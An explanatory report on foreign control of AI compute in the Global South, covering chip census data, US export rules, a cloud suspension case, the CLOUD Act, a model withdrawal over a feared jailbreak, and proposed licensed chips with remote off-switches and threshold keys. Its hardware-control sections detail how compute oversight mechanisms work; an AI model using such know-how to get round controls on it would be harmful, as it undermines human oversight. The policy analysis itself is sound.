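# Digital colonialism objections to foreign control over AI compute in the Global South

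## What AI compute is, who controls it, and what the dispute is about

AI compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the data centres that house them. Most of it is in the United States, and US companies own, operate or supply much of the rest. A government in Nairobi or Lima that wants AI for its hospitals, tax office or police will usually depend on machines that someone abroad can withhold or shut down. Critics call this digital colonialism because, in their view, foreign ownership and control of digital infrastructure reproduces the dependence and subordination of colonial rule. Others think foreign control may be a good thing where a government would use AI against its own people.

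The host state is the country where the compute is located. A foreign keyholder is a government, company or other body outside the host state that can keep the compute from running by withholding or withdrawing its approval. Examples include a cloud company that can suspend an account and a ministry that can refuse an export licence. The Global South means the countries of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and developing Asia. It is a political grouping, and people disagree about which countries belong to it. China, for example, is in the BRICS group with Brazil, India and South Africa, but it makes its own AI chips and hosts more compute than any country except the United States.

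### Why compute differs from software

The chips are accelerators, processors built to do many calculations at once. Training a model, which means building it from data, can take thousands of accelerators working together as a single machine. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer users, can use fewer and weaker chips. Accelerators are located in government-funded facilities, companies' private clusters, and public clouds, which rent them to anyone who pays.

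Anyone can copy a program at almost no cost and keep using the copy. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, a 2026 op-ed from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), applies this point to AI models. Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Washington cannot switch off weights that Malaysia has already downloaded. But running the model still requires chips, which cannot be downloaded.

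Large clusters of them are also hard to move. A training cluster can draw hundreds of megawatts, and air alone cannot cool a rack that draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts (Cruzes 2026, *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*). Many countries cannot meet those demands even if they have the money. Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre in May 2026 because, according to SAIIA, it would have taken a third of the country's generating capacity.

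A country can use compute without hosting it. The World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders, and a firm in Accra can rent accelerators in Frankfurt. But hosting gives a state more legal control. Vili Lehdonvirta, a researcher at Oxford, told TIME that a state can enforce compliance when the infrastructure is on its own territory. When a country rents compute from abroad, others hold that power. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* describes this power using two ideas from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman: whoever controls the hub of a network can watch what passes through it and can cut users off.

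### Location, operator and chip supplier

Governments and vendors use the phrase "sovereign compute" for several different things. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) distinguish between how much compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators. When a data centre's owner and operator are different firms, the operator, which runs the site or sells the cloud service, has day-to-day control.

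*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) reports the first edition of a census of public cloud compute by Oxford Internet Institute researchers. It sorts countries by the kind of chip available there. "Compute North" countries host compute fit for training, "Compute South" countries host compute more suited to inference, and "Compute Desert" countries host no public cloud AI compute.

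The 2025 edition covers nine cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70 percent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large linked data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI accelerators. Twenty-four countries had hardware for training, which makes them Compute North in the earlier paper's terms, and nine had hardware for inference only, which makes them Compute South. The rest of the world, more than 150 countries, is in the Desert. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one.

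The census records which types of chip a site offers but not how many, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which sets out the census's method. A small room of training-grade chips therefore counts the same as an enormous campus. The census also leaves out private clusters, university machines and local cloud companies, and it may already be out of date for Latin America. S&P Global (2026) counted 17 cloud regions there in January 2026, up from eight in 2023, though its count includes regions with no AI chips.

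*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so. Many writers still quote an older split of 75 and 15 percent, which comes from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That dataset lists individual supercomputers, so comparing the two splits does not show that China's share fell. Any figure for China is also uncertain because Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in roughly a third of the country's compute.

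The poorest countries' share of AI compute is too small to register in either Epoch AI estimate. The World Bank has figures by income group for co-location data centres, which rent space to many tenants. In June 2025 high-income countries had 77 percent of this capacity, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent, and low-income countries less than a tenth of one percent. The figures cover all kinds of computing, so the gap in AI compute is probably wider.

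**Operator.** Companies often run AI-equipped regions outside their home country. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, another report on the 2025 census (it gives the number of countries as 32), says that US companies operate 87 of these regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 26 of the regions are in the United States, so at least 61 of the US-run ones must be in other countries.

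It matters legally who operates a data centre, because a state can claim authority over its own companies wherever they work, as well as over what happens on its territory. To measure the reach of this authority, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, searched for data centre projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool and checked every entry by hand. They identified 775 projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total by investment value, which the researchers use as a stand-in for computing capacity. Confirmed domestic operators had 11 percent of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the US share of value was 56 percent.

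Those numbers have several limitations. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value, partly because the list includes planned sites. Without that portion, the US share is about three quarters. They also report that "foreign" companies operate 53 percent of the value, but that figure seems to combine the US-run projects with all the Chinese-run ones, including some inside China. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction. The foreign operators also include Chinese companies, which were prominent in Ghana, Zambia and Senegal.

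Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim some authority over. They start from an industry figure that 54 percent of capacity is on US soil, add 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, and arrive at about 76 percent. This is an estimate of possible legal claims, and whether a claim turns into control depends on the company's cooperation, treaties, and how strongly the host state resists.

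Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies held just over 5 percent.

The choice of **chip supplier** is the most limited of all. Nvidia, a US company, accounts for over 60 percent of total compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project for which they had any chip information. Huawei is the main Chinese alternative, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

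Even the United States does not control this layer alone, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. But the United States has bargaining power that Zambia lacks, because its companies design the chips and own the clouds, and its government writes the export rules.

### A data centre on African soil

Suppose a US cloud company runs a data centre outside Johannesburg, filled with Nvidia chips. As the host state, South Africa can tax the site, inspect it, hold the operator to South African data law and cut the electricity. But it cannot keep the machines running against the operator's will. The company controls the accounts and the management software, and can suspend a customer. The US government can give orders to the company and refuse a licence for the next shipment of chips. (A separate section covers the legal and commercial means of doing this.) If South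 African officials seized the building, they would have the hardware, but they might not have the administrators' credentials and could not count on spare parts or replacements. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the practical ability to control the system. In this example, South Africa would have considerable legal sovereignty but little operational sovereignty.

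A local operator reduces dependence on foreign companies but doesn't end it. Cassava Technologies, an African company, has built what it calls an AI factory using Nvidia hardware, and SAIIA points out that Nvidia is also a Cassava shareholder. Cassava's customers no longer have to worry about an American cloud company closing their accounts, but the next generation of chips still comes from Nvidia.

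*The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks 185 government-backed projects that their sponsors tie to national strategic interests. More than three fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve a US company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 percent at the index's release in April 2026 to 37 percent in its June data. Still, CNAS concludes that building a national data centre to avoid US cloud providers only moves a country's exposure to another layer of US technology.

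Money explains part of this. The University of Cape Town is using an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million to build a locally governed, shared facility for African researchers. In the same index, Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion, and Oracle, a US company, operates it.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI have responded to this demand with products they market as sovereign. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys these products and concludes that they increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of dependence on foreign suppliers rather than end it. Part of the problem is that "sovereignty" has several meanings. A service that keeps data onshore gives a state the ability to regulate what crosses its borders. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), following the political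 scientist Stephen Krasner, calls this interdependence sovereignty. It is valuable, but it does not determine who can turn the service off.

### The two claims

Critics in the Global South claim that foreign control of compute reproduces colonial dependence, because their countries supply data and customers while ownership and the power to set the rules stay abroad. Such a state is formally independent, but outsiders decide what may run on the machines it uses, at what price and for how long.

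The opposing claim is that a foreign veto can protect citizens from their own rulers. AI could let a government watch and police its population without the thousands of willing officials that repression used to need, and a ruler who needs foreign approval to run the computers has less freedom to use them this way. Many Western analysts share the fear behind this claim. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), for example, warns that AI will give authoritarian governments new tools for repression at home, but it proposes that democracies build more compute, which is a different remedy from a veto over other countries' computers.

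Both claims can be true of the same data centre, because the charge of colonialism concerns a people's relationship with the outsiders who hold power over it, while the argument for a veto concerns its relationship with its own government. A foreign veto may make citizens safer from their president but more exposed to a foreign government they cannot vote for. Whoever can shut down a data centre to stop the secret police from using it can also shut it down in a trade dispute, and in either case the hospitals that rent space there lose service.

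Proving one claim therefore does not refute the other, since a veto may save lives even if the people who hold it have no right to it. Both harms can also occur together. For example, a foreign government on good terms with a dictator can leave his surveillance system running while cutting off the newspapers that oppose him.

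## How compute and AI services are cut off from abroad today

Foreign governments and companies can already cut off a country or company's access to compute and AI services in three ways. A government can refuse a licence to ship chips, a cloud or software company can suspend a customer's account, and an AI developer can withdraw a model. A suspended account stops working the same day, while a country refused a chip licence misses its next delivery but can usually keep running the chips it has.

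### Chip export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which foreign buyers may have advanced AI chips. It does this under the Export Administration Regulations, which require companies to get a licence before sending listed technologies to certain countries or customers. TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, but BIS claims authority over those too, under a rule covering foreign-made chips whose production relies on certain US software, technology or equipment. BIS also controls resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country.

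From October 2022, BIS used these powers mainly to keep advanced chips from China. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The table is based on the summary in the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

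| Tier | Countries | Terms for a local buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, mostly in Europe, plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan | Usually no individual licence; BIS presumed approval where a buyer did need one |
| 2 | Every country not in the other tiers, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa | BIS presumed approval up to a national cap and refused after that |
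| 3 | Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela, Sudan and Zimbabwe | BIS presumed refusal |

No African or Latin American country was in tier 1. Eight African states were in tier 3 because BIS reused its existing list of arms-embargoed countries.

The cap for each tier 2 country for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a TPP of just under 16,000, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. India might well have reached it, but Senegal would not have come close. Each buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without counting toward its country's cap. BIS could up to double the cap for a government that promised to protect the chips in line with US security interests.

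The ownership terms matter more for the argument about colonialism. Companies headquartered in tier 1 could apply for a status that let them build data centres in tier 2 countries without using up the host's allowance, subject to limits on how they distributed their computing power globally. Tier 2 companies could apply for a narrower status with a ceiling in each country, and in some cases BIS would grant it only after the host government had given assurances to the US government. Holders of either status could not train the most advanced models outside tier 1 unless BIS agreed. An American company would therefore have found it easier than a Nigerian one to build a large data centre in Lagos, and neither could have trained a frontier model there without US permission.

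Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, and public comments were due the same day. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, shipments counted against each country's allowance from 1 January, two weeks before the bureau published the rule. A government that disliked its tier could submit a comment, negotiate an assurance or complain through its diplomats.

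The complaints may have worked. On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officers not to enforce it. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies, and it is hard to tell whose counted for more.

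No general replacement came for 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept an older requirement that covers companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) repeated this requirement and assured bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips already in place. Over the same period, the administration relaxed its controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, while Congress pushed to tighten them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls US policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and warns middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control.

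### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could legally rent them in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap. It is an interim final rule, so it applies at once and the agency takes comments afterwards. The Commerce Department issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

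Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will supply more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The rule is obviously aimed at China, but it covers the same countries as tier 3 of the AI Diffusion Rule, including Sudan and Zimbabwe. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt.

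The rule also covers chips already in a data centre. If a Malaysian operator begins renting that much capacity to a Chinese company next year, it needs a licence even though nobody is shipping anything. Operators that were already providing such a service have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is now regulating how hardware is used inside the host state as well as its export. But the sanction is still mostly the loss of later shipments, and BIS gains no technical means of switching the machines off.

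Another part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, on the ground that the risk of diversion there is too high. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, so a Brazilian cloud company needs US permission to buy the chips but its American competitor in São Paulo does not. For these five countries, this restores in simpler form the advantage that the AI Diffusion Rule gave American owners.

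Host governments have much to worry about in the BIS rule and few ways to respond. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. BIS put the rule on public display on 16 November, three days before it took effect. Anyone, including a foreign government, can comment until 19 January 2027. Licensing is a matter between BIS and the companies involved, and BIS will judge remote-access applications case by case.

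### Location checks under the Chip Security Act

BIS cannot enforce any of this well without knowing where the chips end up. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of checking. As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law but had not yet done so. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

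Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, and Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or physical methods. The checks could be as mild as periodic audits at the buyer's site or as strict as requiring the chip itself to signal its location. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, objects that smugglers can move chips out of the building before an audit they know is coming.

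There is some dispute about whether that strict version is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its later conduct fits Foster's account fairly well. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies abroad would have to run Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that can track processors so that the US government can audit them. Nvidia's contracts may therefore subject customers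 abroad to location checks before Congress passes a law requiring them.

*Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes location verification as a way to help regulators find out where chips are. A chip that failed the check would keep running. The next section explains proposals that go well beyond the Act, for chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence.

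### Cloud and software operators

A cloud company can stop serving a customer without a government licence, and its contract usually lets it suspend accounts for legal reasons. The case of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, shows how quickly this can happen. The case concerned email and office software, but a provider that also rents out AI chips could suspend a customer's access to them in much the same way.

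On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara as part of a package of measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. It did so mainly because Rosneft, a Russian oil company, owns 49.13 percent of Nayara, according to WorldECR (2025), a trade journal on export controls. Nayara has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and 7 percent of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global.

Microsoft cut off Nayara on Monday 28 July, according to the Indian news site Rediff (2025). Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that employees lost Outlook and Teams, and that the company turned to Rediff's email service as a stopgap. Nayara also complained that it could not access its own data. In a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), it said that it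 had "fully paid-up licences" for the products it had lost.

It is not obvious whose decision this was. The EU had sanctioned Nayara as part of its measures against Russia, but Microsoft is an American company and Nayara was using the service in India. Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension and blamed "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the EU measures. Microsoft does a great deal of business in Europe and presumably did not want to risk a European court ruling that it had interpreted the sanctions too leniently. India's government had no part in the EU's decision to sanction Nayara or in Microsoft's decision to cut off the Indian refinery's email.

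Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, claiming breach of contract and seeking an interim injunction. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, before the hearing. The court then recorded that the immediate grievance was over, told Microsoft to address any further concerns, and allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred. Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the company withdrew its petition. On either account, the court did not rule on whether a foreign company may cut off an Indian customer because of European sanctions.

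It is also unclear why Microsoft changed course. Its spokesperson said it was committed to its customers in India and was in discussions with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. The timing suggests the lawsuit helped. Nayara was able to sue an Indian subsidiary, Microsoft Corporation (India), in an Indian court, and Microsoft would not have wanted an adverse precedent in such a big market. A customer in a country where its supplier has no office would have had a harder time.

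The suspension itself probably did limited damage. Nayara reduced output at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, both of which followed from the sanctions. The case is better evidence of how easily a supplier can cut off a major company than of the effects of a long cutoff.

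### The CLOUD Act

A foreign government may be more interested in obtaining a customer's data than in cutting off its service. The main US law on obtaining such data is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, of 2018. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering whether a US warrant could oblige Microsoft to hand over emails from a server in Ireland. The Act settled the question by requiring cloud and communications providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

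If a Kenyan ministry stores its files with an American cloud company, a US court can order the company to produce them, even if the ministry insists, for the sake of sovereignty, that they stay on a server in Nairobi. A US court can also order a non-American provider to produce files if it does enough business in the United States to come under US jurisdiction. The server's location affects which other laws apply.

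Under the Act, investigators need a warrant or another form of legal process to obtain foreign data, and for the contents of messages they generally have to convince a judge that there is probable cause of a crime. The Act also does not require companies to decrypt data they cannot read, so a ministry can protect its files by encrypting them and keeping the keys. Encryption protects AI work less well, because a chip normally has to process data in readable form.

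The provider has most of the legal options for challenging an order. The Act lets it ask a court to cancel or modify an order if complying would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States, provided the customer is not American and does not live in the United States. Britain and Australia signed the first of these agreements. Where there is no agreement, the provider can still appeal to comity, the older principle that courts should give some weight to foreign law. The Kenyan government would have to rely on the provider to object on its behalf, and if the order came with a secrecy requirement, the government might not know about it.

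The CLOUD Act therefore enables surveillance but gives nobody the power to shut a service down. In Farrell and Newman's terms, it lets whoever controls the hub of the network watch what passes through, whereas in the Nayara case a user was cut off. These problems call for different remedies, though people who worry about sovereignty often conflate them. Encryption would not have kept Nayara's service running, and having a second email provider would not protect data from a warrant.

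### Withdrawing a model

In June 2026 the US government used export controls on an AI model. Anthropic, a US developer, had released its most powerful model as Fable 5, for the general public, and as Mythos 5, with certain safeguards lifted, for a limited group of users. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export control powers on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

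The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. US export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in the world, including Americans, rather than try to sort its users by nationality.

The stated reason was a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Officials feared that hostile users could bypass Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disagreed, describing the problem as narrow and saying it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Relations between the two were already strained. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the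 models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

The legal basis for the June order is open to question. Wiley notes that BIS had not historically treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export, so long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. Fable 5's users were in much the same position, since they sent requests to the model and received answers. The AI Diffusion Rule had required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced models, but BIS was not enforcing the rule and abolished that part of it in November. No court reviewed the June order, because Anthropic complied and negotiated.

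Customers lost access immediately, but Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so a company in Jakarta could switch to a weaker model from the same supplier. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products had to find every place where their software called it and reroute the requests.

The government restored access in stages. In late June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The staged return may reflect Anthropic's original release, which also began with a select group. For about a week, Brazilian companies were not eligible for the access that some American companies had. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test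 future frontier models before release and assign research teams to work on the government's concerns, but foreign governments got no comparable role. It also proposed developing a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The order applied to a model, not to hardware in a host state. No data centre in Africa or Asia stopped running because of it, and it did not affect anyone using downloaded weights, like those behind Malaysia's national AI programme. A country with all the chips it wants can therefore still lose the best models overnight if its hospitals and ministries use them through an American company's servers.

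### Purpose and prior hearing

None of the decisions to cut off access had the stated purpose of protecting people in the country that lost it. BIS justified both of its chip rules on grounds of US national security and foreign policy. The November rule cites weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation as threats to American interests, though they can hurt people anywhere. The EU's aim was to put pressure on Russia. The CLOUD Act, which doesn't cut off anyone's access, is meant to help American investigators.

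The June order might still have made Filipinos safer, since a hacker who jailbroke Fable 5 could attack a hospital in Manila as easily as one in Ohio. But that would have been a side effect, and the public reasons for the order include no comparison of this benefit with what Filipinos lost when they were cut off from the model. Export restrictions are sometimes meant to protect people abroad, though those described here were not. In 2019, for example, the Commerce Department restricted sales to Hikvision and other Chinese surveillance companies because of the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

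The cases differ in how much chance those affected had to object beforehand. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect before BIS had read any comments on it, but governments had four months to protest before companies had to comply, and so before most of the harm. The rule was dropped before that deadline. Buyers in Brazil and Indonesia had three days' public notice of the November rule and can comment only now that it is in force. Nayara was heard in court only after Microsoft had acted. As a company on the sanctions list, it could also challenge its listing before the EU's courts, but again only afterwards. In the Anthropic case, only Anthropic seems to have had any warning. Bove, citing Politico, writes that its chief executive had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

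So no affected government had a right to state its case before the decision, but some of those affected got a hearing before the worst of the damage or soon after it, apparently because they had bargaining power. The opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule included the American chip industry and close US allies, and Nayara could sue Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. A small country that buys few chips and has no large American company on its soil would lack both kinds of bargaining power.

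## How a shared key to AI hardware would work, and who would hold it

Several researchers have proposed building AI chips that can be switched off after a country has acquired them, which export controls cannot do. In their designs, a chip runs only while it has a valid licence, and the issuer can stop the chip by declining to renew its licence. A single authority could control the licences, or several parties could hold keys under a threshold scheme. The scheme would require a minimum number of them to agree, so that no government could decide alone.

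### A chip that runs on a licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. He would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block performs some simple but essential operation, such as addition or passing data along, and stops when its licence runs out. The cycle has four steps:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
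2. The authoriser signs the number with a private key, a secret code that nobody else has. The signed number is the licence, and it is valid only for that request.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero the block halts, and the chip can no longer do useful work.

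A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 of them would take up only about half a percent of an Nvidia H100.

The chip stops working unless it keeps receiving new licences. Petrie designed it this way because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that may be offline in an unknown place. A foreign keyholder can therefore shut down a data centre in the host state by doing nothing. The data centre would also shut down if the keyholder's servers failed or its government collapsed. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore contact. The allowance also resets to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a data centre in Lagos would need new licences after any outage that its backup generators did not cover.

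Petrie does not say who should authorise the chips, though he mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement. Someone would have to decide before production, because the public key is part of the circuit. A government that wanted a key later would have to persuade the existing holders to share theirs, or wait for the next generation of chips.

Other researchers propose similar licences for other purposes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would give each chip a budget of calculations that a central authority could decline to renew, as a "pause button" for AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says it may be possible to add licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. It adds that renewal can depend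 on a chip reporting its location or activity. A keyholder that at first required only a chip's location could therefore later require reports on its activity too.

### Requiring several signatures

Sastry and colleagues gave an early account of multi-party control in 2024. As Ansari (2026) summarizes it in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a training run would start only after every required party had signed it cryptographically. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares it to distributing a veto.

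*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable system, which could require signatures for particular training runs or for any use of the chip. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second device, a guarantee processor, and everything going into or out of the chip would pass through this processor. The guarantee processor could prove facts about the chip's work without revealing the model, such as that training used less than a certain amount of computation. It could also enforce rules, or block the chip until a licence arrived. Depending on the configuration, a licence might need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them.

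Host states have reason to care whether the keyholders control rules or licences. A rule against training models above a certain size would apply to both Kenya and France, whereas a licensing authority could approve France and refuse Kenya. But a general rule can still target one country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion paper, gives the example of a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, and concedes that no clear mechanism could ensure neutral rules.

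The same project has a partial solution for the hospital that loses its computers in someone else's dispute. A chip whose licence expired could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" instead of halting. It would still work in small clusters, and it could still run particular models that some authority had irrevocably approved as safe. *International Security Applications* compares this to a bill of rights. A hospital using an approved model to read X-rays would keep its service even if the keyholders disapproved of its government. But the baseline would be very hard to build into early versions, and the designers have not settled who would approve the models.

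### How close the technology is

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. The ratings are based on a literature review, with the more cautious rating used where sources disagree. Off-switches and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are both rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Multi-party control of training runs is rated "speculative". It has no prototype either, and nobody has worked out who should sign, how to manage the keys, or what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

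Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 can check that its firmware is genuine and prove this to another machine. Ansari rates licensing built on such commercial features as feasible in the near term, but not against a hostile government that physically holds the chips. Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features by licence, is a commercial precedent. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, compared it with a scheme in which an unlicensed AI chip would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance.

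Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. AI systems that help design and check chips may well shorten the first stage, but the second depends on how quickly buyers replace their existing hardware. Unless licences added through firmware prove workable, a shared key could not control a data centre filled with today's chips until those chips are replaced.

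Ansari rates remote disablement as technically requiring R&D and politically speculative, because many states would find it unacceptable for a few chip-producing countries to have this much power over them. Ansari contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely.

### How many keyholders can authorise or block

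In a threshold scheme with n keyholders, any k of them can authorise an action. To block it, enough of them must refuse that fewer than k are left, so blocking takes n − k + 1. (*International Security Applications* gives the number as n − k, which is one too few. If two holders out of five refuse, the other three can still sign.)

Suppose Kenya hosts a data centre whose chips run only with a licence signed by three of five keyholders. Kenya holds one key, and four foreign governments hold one each. To get a licence approved, Kenya needs two of the foreign governments to sign with it. To block one, it needs two of them to refuse as well, since otherwise the other three can sign without it. Any three of the foreign governments can therefore approve or block a licence without Kenya's agreement, while Kenya can do neither alone.

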